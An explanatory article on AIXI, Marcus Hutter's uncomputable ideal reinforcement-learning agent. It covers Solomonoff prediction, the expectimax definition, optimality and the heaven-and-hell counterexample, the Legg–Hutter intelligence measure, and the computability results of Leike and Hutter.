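# AIXI and the Pessimistic Agents Derived from It

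## Agents, environments and prediction by program length

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent starts by treating every computable world as possible and giving simpler worlds more weight. It updates those weights with experience and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged across the weighted worlds. No real computer can run AIXI, but researchers study it as a model of reward maximisation without limits on computing power. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but concede that a significant gap separates the theory from current practice.

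Since 2020, Michael Cohen, Hutter and their co-authors have kept most of this framework but changed the agent's decision rule. Their agents avoid novelty and ask a trusted human or policy for help. Both AIXI and these later agents rest on a very general form of reinforcement learning and a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

### The interaction loop

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends over a network, and its observations are the readings from its cameras and other sensors. The reward comes from a human supervisor or from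 a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal.

The history, written $h_{<t}$, is the full record of actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. A shorter summary is not enough in general, because something the robot saw an hour ago may matter now. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. The environment $\mu$ fixes the probability of each observation and reward after every history and action. The agent does not know $\mu$, so it works with hypotheses about it. Each hypothesis is called a world-model, written $\nu$, and is a complete set of such probabilities.

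This set-up assumes that the agent and the world are separate and interact only through the agent's actions and the observations and rewards it receives. Leike remarks that this separation is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go but often false otherwise, because a real machine's hardware is part of the world it acts on.

### Value and discounting

An agent with no final step can collect an infinite total of reward under many different policies, and infinite totals give no ranking. Discounting removes the problem by making later rewards count for less. The commonest scheme multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of a policy is then the expected discounted sum of the rewards still to come. In the notation of Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*,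 lightly adapted, the value of $\pi$ in the world-model $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\big[\, r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \cdots \;\big|\; h_{<t} \,\big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the futures that can arise when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$, each weighted by its probability. The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the value, so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1 and no reward has value 0. The optimal value $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value that any policy reaches in $\nu$.

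The discount factor strongly affects behaviour. Take a policy that earns nothing for ten steps and a reward of 1 at every step after that. With $\gamma = 0.99$ its value is $0.99^{10}$, about 0.90. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is about 0.35, so a steady reward of 0.4 per step starting now would be worth more to the agent. Leike measures this far-sightedness by the effective horizon, the number of steps that contains all but a small share of the total weight. If that share is one per cent, the horizon is 44 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. The theory does not determine which discount factor is right, and Genewein and colleagues say that the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique solution when the task has no fixed end.

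### Which assumptions go, and which stay

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, a world in which the latest observation (the "state") contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Many guarantees for reinforcement learning algorithms also assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The usual algorithms learn by visiting every state many times. Atari games fit these assumptions fairly well. When the agent loses, the game restarts, so the agent has little reason to be careful.

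Leike drops these assumptions. The current observation is not enough to act on when, for example, a shopper in a supermarket has to remember which items are missing at home. The real world also does not fit a fixed template with a finite list of states. And a robot that drives off a cliff cannot try again. It is in a trap, a situation from which no later action can recover the lost reward.

One standard guarantee depends on the assumption that an agent can recover from its mistakes. It limits the reward that the agent loses while learning, and the limit grows in proportion to the world's diameter, the average number of steps that a policy needs to get from one state to any other. A single trap makes the diameter infinite, because no route leads out, so the guarantee sets no limit in the case that matters for an agent whose mistakes might be permanent.

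The agent's list of hypotheses must contain the true environment. AIXI's list consists of the computable worlds, so the true environment is assumed to be computable. Leike defends this assumption by pointing out that current theories of physics are computable and that a finite volume with finite energy holds only finite information. Genewein and colleagues call the general claim widely accepted but not undisputed, and mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may involve incomputable physics. The class of computable worlds is broad, and includes worlds whose rules change over time and worlds that contain other learning agents, provided those agents are computable.

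### Programs as a measure of simplicity

In 1936 Alan Turing described a minimal computer: a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, according to a finite table of rules. A function is computable if some Turing machine can calculate it. The Church–Turing thesis holds that these machines can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. It is not a theorem, but Rathmanner and Hutter note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that every serious attempt to define "fixed procedure" has arrived at the same class of functions. A universal Turing machine $U$ takes a description of any other machine as input and imitates that machine, much as an ordinary computer runs whatever program the user loads.

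The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and halt. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One is a thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print. The other is random, so any program that prints it must in effect contain it. For a world-model $\nu$, $K(\nu)$ is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies the probabilities in $\nu$. No algorithm can compute $K$ for every string, so $K$ is used in theorems rather than in practice.

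$K$ also depends on the choice of $U$. For any string, however intricate, one can build a universal machine with that string wired in, so that its shortest program is one bit long. If an interpreter of $c$ bits lets one machine run another's programs, however, complexities on the first machine exceed those on the second by at most $c$. Under the weighting scheme below, $c$ extra bits reduce a program's weight by a factor of $2^c$, which can be enormous. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this mostly a philosophical nuisance, assuming that natural machines have short interpreters for one another, though they concede that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". Leike considers the problem more serious because the constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for every choice of machine.

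### Solomonoff's method

Solomonoff asked how a sequence of symbols will continue when nobody knows the process behind it. His answer was to take every program whose output begins with the data so far, give each a weight of 2 to the minus its length, and add up the weights:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\;U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}.$$

The predicted probability that the symbol $a$ follows $x$ is $M(xa)/M(x)$. Fair coin flips produce a particular program of $n$ bits with probability $2^{-n}$, so $M(x)$ is the probability that $U$, given random bits as input, prints something that starts with $x$. Short programs dominate the sum, in keeping with Ockham's razor, but the sum includes every program that fits the data, in keeping with the Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep all theories that agree with the evidence.

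Suppose that only two programs fit the data so far, one of 3 bits and one of 5. (Real programs are longer, but the arithmetic is the same.) Their weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$, so the program that is two bits shorter has four times the weight. Dividing each weight by their sum, $5/32$, gives relative weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the 3-bit program prints 0 next and the 5-bit program prints 1, the combined prediction gives 0 a probability of 0.8. If a 1 appears instead, the 3-bit program no longer fits the data, and the 5-bit program has all the weight.

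Elimination is this abrupt only because each program produces a single output. Suppose instead that the two programs describe probabilistic world-models that have fitted the data equally well, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The 3-bit model gives a 1 at the next step probability 0.1, and the 5-bit model gives it 0.9. The weighted average of these predictions, called the mixture, is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$. If a 1 appears, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to a 1, then divides by 0.26. The new weights are about 0.31 and 0.69. After a second 1, with the same two predictions, they are about 0.05 and 0.95. The 3-bit model still has some weight, and a run of 0s would increase it again.

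In general, a mixture $\xi$ over world-models with prior weights $w(\nu)$ works as follows once actions enter:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\; \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t), \qquad w(\nu \mid h_{<t+1}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)},$$

where $e_t$ stands for the observation and reward at step $t$. The programs now receive the agent's actions as input and predict only what comes back. Setting $w(\nu)$ in proportion to $2^{-K(\nu)}$ gives the universal prior, and a mixture of this kind is equivalent to Solomonoff's sum over programs.

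Some programs print a few symbols and then halt or loop forever without printing more. If the 5-bit program in the deterministic example stops printing, the probabilities for the next symbol add up to 0.8 instead of 1. A probability assignment whose total may fall below 1 in this way is called a semimeasure. Dividing each probability by the total restores an ordinary probability distribution, but its mathematical behaviour is slightly different.

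### How many errors the method can make

The mixture contains the true environment with some prior weight $w_\mu$, so it gives any data at least $w_\mu$ times their true probability. The main guarantee follows from this bound.

To turn this into a statement about errors, one needs a way to measure how far a prediction is from the truth. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ is

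$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree, and very large when $P$ often produces outcomes that are nearly impossible under $Q$. If $P$ is a fair coin and $Q$ gives heads probability 0.999, the divergence is about 2.76. If the roles are swapped, so that the coin lands heads with probability 0.999 and the prediction is fifty-fifty, the divergence is only about 0.69. If $Q$ gives probability zero to something that $P$ can produce, the divergence is infinite.

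When $P$ is the truth and $Q$ is the mixture, the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds $1/w_\mu$, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, however long the sequence runs. Rathmanner and Hutter state that in a deterministic world, the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong symbols therefore sum over all time to at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. For the 5-bit program, that is $\ln 32$, about 3.5. Leike gives a simpler bound on the number of mistakes made by a predictor that always names the most likely next symbol. When the predictor is wrong, the true symbol had probability at most one half, so each mistake at least halves the probability of the data under the mixture. That probability can never fall below $w_\mu$, so a world with prior weight $1/32$ allows at most five mistakes.

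Even a perfect forecaster is sometimes wrong in a random world, so a predictor is judged by how close its probabilities are to the true ones. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (2007) gives the example of a weather forecaster, whose announced chance of rain should be close to the true chance. Solomonoff proved the first bound of this kind 14 years after his original theory, according to Hutter's 1999 paper *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. It limits the total squared distance between predicted and true probabilities in terms of the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution. Rathmanner and Hutter give a version with a slightly different distance, whose expected total is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Under the universal prior this is about $0.69\,K(\mu)$, plus a constant, so the limit on total error is lower for simpler worlds.

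This result doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, but it does require the truth to be among the hypotheses. For any given predictor, Leike describes a sequence that always continues with the symbol the predictor rates no likelier than the alternative. The sequence is deterministic, but the predictor does no better on it than random guessing.

The bound also limits the total error but not when errors occur, so a predictor can be right a million times in a row and still make a mistake later. Leike shows that Solomonoff's predictions approach certainty more slowly than any computable rate, even though they include few mistakes. In a world with traps, the timing of mistakes may matter more than their number.

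An agent must predict more than the next step, because value depends on the whole future. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that, with probability 1, the mixture's predictions about the entire future converge to the true ones. Leike concludes that an agent comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly. This conclusion does not extend to policies the agent never tries.

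Suppose the 3-bit and 5-bit world-models make the same predictions about what follows when the robot turns left. If it turns right, the 3-bit model predicts no reward ever again, while the 5-bit model predicts a reward of 1 at every step. As long as the robot always turns left, both models give each observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. Even if both predict a million steps perfectly, the odds are still four to one that turning right ends all reward, regardless of what it would actually do.

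## Hutter's definition of AIXI, 2000 to 2005

Solomonoff's method uses experience to predict what will happen next, but it does not choose actions. Hutter's 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined it with sequential decision theory, which works out the best series of actions when the probabilities are known. The result was AIXI, which Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* covers at length.

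Part of Hutter's aim was to give artificial intelligence an exact problem to solve. He observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that with unlimited computing power, perfect chess becomes trivial but driving a car does not, because nobody has defined the driving problem precisely. He offered AIXI as a definition that covers both.

### Planning in a known world

Suppose first that the agent knows the true environment $\mu$, as a blackjack player knows the cards and the rules, and that it will live for $m$ steps. It can find the best policy by working backwards. At the last step it takes each possible action in turn, averages the reward over the possible percepts (a percept is an observation together with its reward), and picks the action with the highest average. One step earlier it does the same, but adds to each reward the best expected total obtainable from there on. Without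 discounting, the rule for every step is

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) = \max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)\,\big[\, r_t + V^*_\mu(h_{<t+1}) \,\big],$$

where $e_t$ is the percept at step $t$ and the value after step $m$ is zero. The procedure is called expectimax, because it alternates expectations and maxima.

The agent has to add up rewards over many steps because the next reward can be uninformative. In Hutter's example, a chess-playing agent receives a reward only when it wins. If it maximised only the next reward, it would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another.

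All of this was already known in 2000. Hutter's contribution was to replace the known $\mu$ with the mixture $\xi$ over all computable world-models. He called the informed agent AIμ and the new one AIξ. He told readers to pronounce AIξ as "aixi" and to write it without Greek letters.

### The equation from the inside out

Written out in full, AIXI's action at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big( r_t + \cdots + r_m \big) \sum_{p\,:\;U(p,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}.$$

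The innermost sum, on the right, covers one sequence of actions and percepts, made up of the agent's history so far and one imagined future up to step $m$. It adds the weights of all programs $p$ that print exactly the percepts in the sequence when the universal machine $U$ runs them with the actions in the sequence as input. A program must print each percept before it reads the next action, so it cannot respond to actions the agent has not yet taken.

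AIXI also learns through this sum. A program that got any past percept wrong is missing from the sum for every imagined future, so only programs that fit the history can influence the decision. Dividing the remaining weights by their total would turn them into probabilities, but Hutter leaves this step out because the total is the same whichever action the agent considers.

The next factor is the reward that the agent would collect in the imagined future. The alternating sums and maxima are the expectimax procedure, with $\xi$ in place of $\mu$. The maximum over $a_{t+1}$ is to the right of the sum over $e_t$, so the agent can choose $a_{t+1}$ after seeing $e_t$.

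The 2000 paper gives a second form of the definition, which searches over whole policies instead of single actions. In the notation of the previous section,

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi V_\xi^\pi, \qquad V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

AIXI acts optimally in the mixture. The two forms agree because a policy is a table with one entry for each history, so choosing the best table is equivalent to choosing the best entry for every history. Hutter proves this for a plan of two steps and remarks that longer plans only make the notation messier. The equation on the right expresses a policy's value in the mixture as the average of its values in the individual world-models, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. It comes from Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, and most of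 the optimality results depend on it.

The definition leaves open the choice of universal machine, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and the horizon $m$ or a discounting scheme in its place. Hutter considers only the choice of horizon significantly arbitrary. He has in mind an agent that takes input from something like a video camera, exchanges about 65,000 bits with the world at each step, and lives for about four billion steps. Such an agent will almost never see the same image twice, so it cannot learn by counting what happened when it was in the same state before. It has to rely on programs that capture what different situations have in common.

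### A decision worked through

The agent again has the 3-bit and 5-bit world-models, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It has one step left and can choose between two actions.

| Action | Reward in the 3-bit model | Reward in the 5-bit model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |

AIXI chooses a, although that action yields no reward if the 5-bit model is true. An agent that knew the true model would receive a reward of 1 whichever model was true, which is 0.2 more than AIXI's expected reward.

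With more steps remaining, the agent could recover most of this loss. Action a gives a reward of 1 in one model and 0 in the other, so trying it once reveals which model is true, and the agent can switch to b if the reward is 0. The agent gives up no extra reward to learn here, because the best immediate action is also informative.

Now suppose that a and b are doors that lock behind the agent, so that it receives the same reward at every remaining step. Suppose also that a third action, looking through the keyholes, takes one step, gives no reward and reveals the true model. With $m$ steps left, going straight through door a gives an expected total reward of $0.8m$. Looking first gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first, for a total of $m-1$. With five steps left, both plans give an expected total of 4. With ten, going straight through gives 8 and looking first gives 9, so AIXI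 looks. Under discounting, the comparison is between 0.8 and the discount factor $\gamma$, so AIXI looks if $\gamma$ is above 0.8.

The order of sums and maxima explains why looking has value. If the agent had to fix its sequence of actions in advance, it would go through door a whatever it saw, and looking would only waste a step.

AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for exploration. Genewein and colleagues write that, unlike algorithms that add a bonus for novelty, AIXI explores when it expects the information to increase later reward and stops once it is sufficiently certain. But it calculates the value of a test from its current beliefs. If the world-models it considered most likely implied that looking through a keyhole ended all reward, it would not look, and it would never find out whether those models were right.

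### What Hutter proved and what he expected

Hutter's main claim in the 2000 paper was that "we expect AIξ to be universally optimal." He meant that no other agent without built-in knowledge of its environment could learn or solve problems in significantly fewer steps of interaction. He argued largely by analogy with prediction, where the total error has an upper limit that depends only on the complexity of the true distribution. He had shown that the mixture's predictions still converge to the true probabilities when an agent is acting, as long as they concern the actions the agent actually takes. Between 2000 and 2005 he looked for theorems that would prove AIξ universally optimal.

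AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. Hutter compares this with choosing among slot machines whose odds are unknown. The usual Bayesian solution assumes a prior over the odds and maximises the expected winnings. Many people call that solution optimal, although other approaches are defensible. The comparison is fair, and it shows how much depends on the prior. With equal weights on the two world-models in the table, action b would be worth 0.75 and action a only 0.5.

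Hutter's second result concerns Pareto optimality, which is defined without reference to the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of a class and better in at least one. Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy always has this property. Suppose the table had an extra action that gave a reward of 1 in the 3-bit model and 0.1 in the 5-bit model. It would do at least as well as action a in both models and better in at least one. Its weighted average would also be higher, at 0.82, so an agent that maximises the average would choose it over action a. The same argument works for any class because every world-model has a positive weight.

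Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. Action b is also Pareto optimal, since a is worse than b in one of the two models. Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Hutter therefore also proved a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, which compares gains in some environments with losses in others. Switching from a to b gains 1 in the 5-bit model and loses 0.5 in the 3-bit model. After weighting, the gain is 0.2 and the loss is 0.4. He showed that no change of policy produces a weighted gain larger than its weighted loss. The weights are again the agent's prior, so this result is close to a restatement of Bayes-optimality.

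A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per step approaches the best possible average as the agent's lifetime grows. In his most substantial theorem of the period, Hutter proved that if a self-optimising policy exists for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is also self-optimising.

The proof uses the averaging equation again. Suppose some policy falls short of the optimum by at most 1,000 units of reward over a million steps in every environment of the class. The weighted average of its shortfalls is then at most 1,000. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value, so the weighted average of its shortfalls is no larger. Shortfalls are never negative, so the true environment's prior weight times the shortfall there is also at most 1,000. If that weight is $1/32$, the shortfall is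 at most 32,000, or about 0.03 per step. The prior weight stays fixed as lifetimes grow, so if the other policy's shortfall per step approaches zero in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall per step in the true environment does too.

Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state again and again, so that no mistake is permanent. A simple policy satisfies the condition. In a life of a million steps, it acts at random for the first 10,000, estimates the world's probabilities from what happened, and then follows the best plan for those estimates. Exploration and the remaining errors each reduce the reward by on the order of one per cent, and the loss per step shrinks as the lifetime grows. Repeated games, slot-machine problems and prediction tasks also allow self-optimising policies. In the discounted version, the ergodic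 example requires the agent to become more far-sighted with age, which a constant discount factor prevents because its effective horizon never grows.

None of this establishes the original claim about AIXI. The theorem applies when some policy is self-optimising in every world in the mixture, but AIXI's mixture includes all computable worlds, and no policy is self-optimising in all of them.

### Heaven and hell

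Hutter's own counterexample, which appears from the 2000 paper on, has two environments in which the first action determines every later reward. In one, a first action of 0 leads to heaven, where the reward is always 1, and a first action of 1 leads to hell, where it is always 0. In the other, the two actions have the opposite effects.

Regret is the reward that an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Over a life of 1,000 steps, an agent that begins with 0 has no regret in the first environment and a regret of 1,000 in the second. An agent that begins with 1 has the reverse, and one that flips a coin has an expected regret of 500 in both. No policy does well in both environments, and a longer life increases the regret. AIXI has no experience at the first step, so its prior determines its first action, and the prior depends on the choice of universal machine.

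Both environments have short programs, which in a prediction problem would guarantee few errors. But a single error can lose an agent all of its future reward. Hutter concludes that no useful limit on an agent's losses can depend on the complexity of the environment alone.

A second example supports the same conclusion without any trap. Only one of 1,024 actions earns a reward, and the agent does not know which. Each failure rules out only one action, so in the worst case the agent fails 1,023 times before it succeeds. By contrast, a predictor choosing among 1,024 equally weighted sequences of 0s and 1s makes at most ten mistakes, by the halving argument from the previous section, because it sees the correct symbol after each mistake.

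Hutter responded by counting AIXI's errors instead of comparing total rewards. An error is an action in AIXI's actual history that differs from the one an informed agent would take in the same position. A wrong choice in the heaven and hell example then counts as one error instead of a lifetime of lost reward. He considered this fairer because an agent with no information does not deserve much blame for a wrong guess. He also claimed that the share of errors falls to zero in every problem "of relevance", a qualification he added because he was unsure whether strange environments might be exceptions.

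The change makes the criterion easier to meet but less informative about safety. An agent in hell makes no further errors by this count, because every action there is equally useless, so the robot at the bottom of the cliff would be counted as making very few errors.

Hutter also recognised the problem of the robot that always turns left. An agent that accurately predicts the results of the actions it takes may not accurately predict the results of those it rejects. He could prove that AIXI's errors become rare in environments where accuracy about one action carries over to the others, but he acknowledged that some relevant environments are not like this.

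### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

If AIXI is the best agent under its prior, the same calculation can rank every other agent. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, developed this idea with Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version is

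$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where the sum runs over computable environments. An agent's score is the reward it can expect in each environment, added up with more weight on the simpler ones. If the 3-bit and 5-bit models were the only environments, with weights of $1/8$ and $1/32$, a policy of taking action a would score 0.125 and a policy of taking b would score about 0.094. These are the values 0.8 and 0.6 from the table, before division by the total weight of $5/32$.

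The measure needs a way to weigh early rewards against late ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 per step from the start with one that earns 0.2 per step for 80 steps while it explores, then 1 per step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at step 640, and after 1,000 steps it leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the balance between early and late rewards can differ between environments. Any constant discount factor would give late rewards too little weight in some tasks.

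Legg and Hutter use Ockham's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. A person who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 58, but examiners would mark that answer wrong. Unequal weights also have a technical justification, since infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight if the total is finite.

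The measure ranks general ability above specialized skill. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very highly at chess but can do nothing else, and chess has little weight because it takes many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action gave the most reward after each observation. A learner that also remembers its own last action ranks higher still, because it can discover that alternating between two actions brings reward. One that plans two steps ahead can learn to use a playground slide, where climbing gives no reward but sliding down gives far more than resting at the bottom.

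AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, $\Upsilon$. Apart from a constant factor, $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ in the mixture, and AIXI is the policy that maximises that value. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations in his 2005 book. The high score is therefore no independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. The case for calling it intelligent depends on whether the measure captures what people mean by the word.

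An agent can score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence by doing very well in most simple worlds, without taking special care to avoid an irreversible loss. In one of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or No?" each time. The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no, so after a few rounds an intelligent player always says yes. But if the player says yes in the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots the player. Legg and Hutter maintain that yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew, and that a good measure should reward such answers on average even if they sometimes end in disaster.

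Others have questioned the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Ockham's razor as a basis for the formula. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant standard for systems that have to work in this one. Restricting the list of worlds would address this criticism but would require strong assumptions about which worlds matter. The score is also hard to turn into a real test because, as Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), it can be computed only in the limit of unlimited time.

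### How researchers present AIXI now

Recent accounts claim less for AIXI than the 2000 paper did. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, state that AIXI is optimal in the sense that it has the highest expected reward under the universal prior, not in the sense that it achieves the highest reward in every environment. They compare its relation to practical AI with that of thermodynamics to engine design, in that the theory sets limits but does not supply a blueprint. They refer readers to *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, for the full theory and its open problems.

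The definition has also become shorter and more general. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) define AIXI in one line as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, and call it Bayes-optimal with respect to its prior. Their mixture can range over any countable class of environments, with any positive prior weights. The name therefore also covers agents that use the same decision rule with a much smaller set of hypotheses than all computable worlds.

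## Why AIXI cannot be computed or model itself, and what has been built instead

No computer can carry out AIXI's equation. The weights of the programs that fit the history cannot be added up exactly, and picking the best action is harder still. Because AIXI is itself uncomputable and considers only computable worlds, it cannot consider a world that contains AIXI.

### Which programs fit the history

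AIXI's innermost sum includes only programs that print the observed percepts. Running a program doesn't always show whether it belongs, because one that has printed nothing so far may be stuck in a loop or may print the right percepts after another billion steps. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell these cases apart for every program, a result now known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

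A computer can still approximate the sum. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds a program's weight as soon as that program has printed the whole history. The running total only rises and approaches the true sum, but nobody can tell how much is missing.

Predictions are harder to approximate, because a prediction is the ratio of two such totals. Suppose the 3-bit program that prints 0 next is slow and the 5-bit program that prints 1 is fast. After a thousand steps, only the 5-bit program has reproduced the data, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 1. After a million steps, the 3-bit program has reproduced it too, and the estimate falls to 0.2. After a billion steps, a 4-bit program that also prints 1 might finish, which would raise the estimate to 3/7, about 0.43. The estimate eventually settles, but an observer can never rule out another revision.

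A quantity that a computer can approach in this way is limit computable. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call such a program an anytime algorithm. You can stop it at any moment and get a preliminary answer, which is close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but there is no way to know whether it has. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable. A harder ideal would be useless as a guide to practical research, because an ordinary computer could not even approach it.

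A different definition would not remove the problem. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains why, using an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Leike builds a sequence on which a given predictor fails by always adding a symbol the predictor does not favour. If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence, and none succeeds on all of them. Sterkenburg adds that allowing limit-computable predictors does not help, because a similar construction works against predictors at that level and at every level above it.

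### Why choosing an action is harder

Suppose that after a long computation the estimated values of actions a and b agree to fifty decimal places. If b is slightly better, a longer computation will eventually show it, but if the two are exactly equal, no computation will show that they are. Either action would do in a tie, but a program that chooses the action with the higher estimate may switch between a and b forever, because which estimate is higher may keep changing. A rule such as "choose a in a tie" works only if the program can detect the tie.

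Leike and Hutter get around this by accepting any policy whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The agent can then keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is clearly higher. Because the estimates converge, it switches only finitely often. The margin can also shrink over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little value.

An infinite future causes a separate difficulty because some programs stop printing, which can be read informally as the world ending. Hutter's 2005 definition of value for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends. The other gives 0.01 and then nothing, but the world continues forever. The 2005 definition ranks the second action higher, although the first gives a hundred times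 as much reward. This definition also makes the value harder to compute, since no finite check establishes that a future never ends. Leike and Hutter switch to a recursive definition, which counts every reward the agent receives.

They measure the remaining difficulty on the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems into increasingly hard levels. An ordinary computer can solve the problems on level 1. Level 2 contains the limit-computable problems, which a computer could solve if it had an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program halts. Level 3 requires a second oracle that reports whether programs using the first oracle halt, and so on. The table gives the level that suffices for each version of the agent.

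| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, 2005 definition of value | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, recursive definition | 3 | 2 |
| Agent that knows its computable, never-ending world | 2 | 1 |

The last row shows the effect of ties alone. Even an agent with nothing left to learn cannot always compute an exactly optimal policy, but it can compute one that is arbitrarily close to optimal.

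In their summary, Leike and Hutter say that AIXI is not limit computable but that an $\varepsilon$-optimal version with an infinite horizon is. The positive result holds for every universal machine. The negative result is narrower than the summary suggests. For the 2005 definition of value, they construct particular universal machines for which even the $\varepsilon$-optimal agent is beyond level 2. For an arbitrary machine, they prove only that AIXI is not computable.

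That proof is by contradiction. Suppose some program computes AIXI's policy. Then one can write a world that runs this program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, and gives reward 1 at every step once the agent deviates. This world is computable, so it has some prior weight, say $1/32$. AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so it receives only zeros. It learns to predict them, and eventually expects less than $1/32$ from continuing to follow its policy. But the world that rewards deviation would have produced exactly these zeros, so its weight is still at least $1/32$, and deviating is worth at least that much. AIXI should therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

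Leike and Hutter's companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), places the variants of Solomonoff's prior on the same ladder. Predictions from the ordinary version are on level 2. Removing the programs that stop printing would turn the semimeasure into a proper probability distribution, up to a constant factor, but would raise predictions to level 3. The theory therefore uses the semimeasure, even though its probabilities do not add up to 1.

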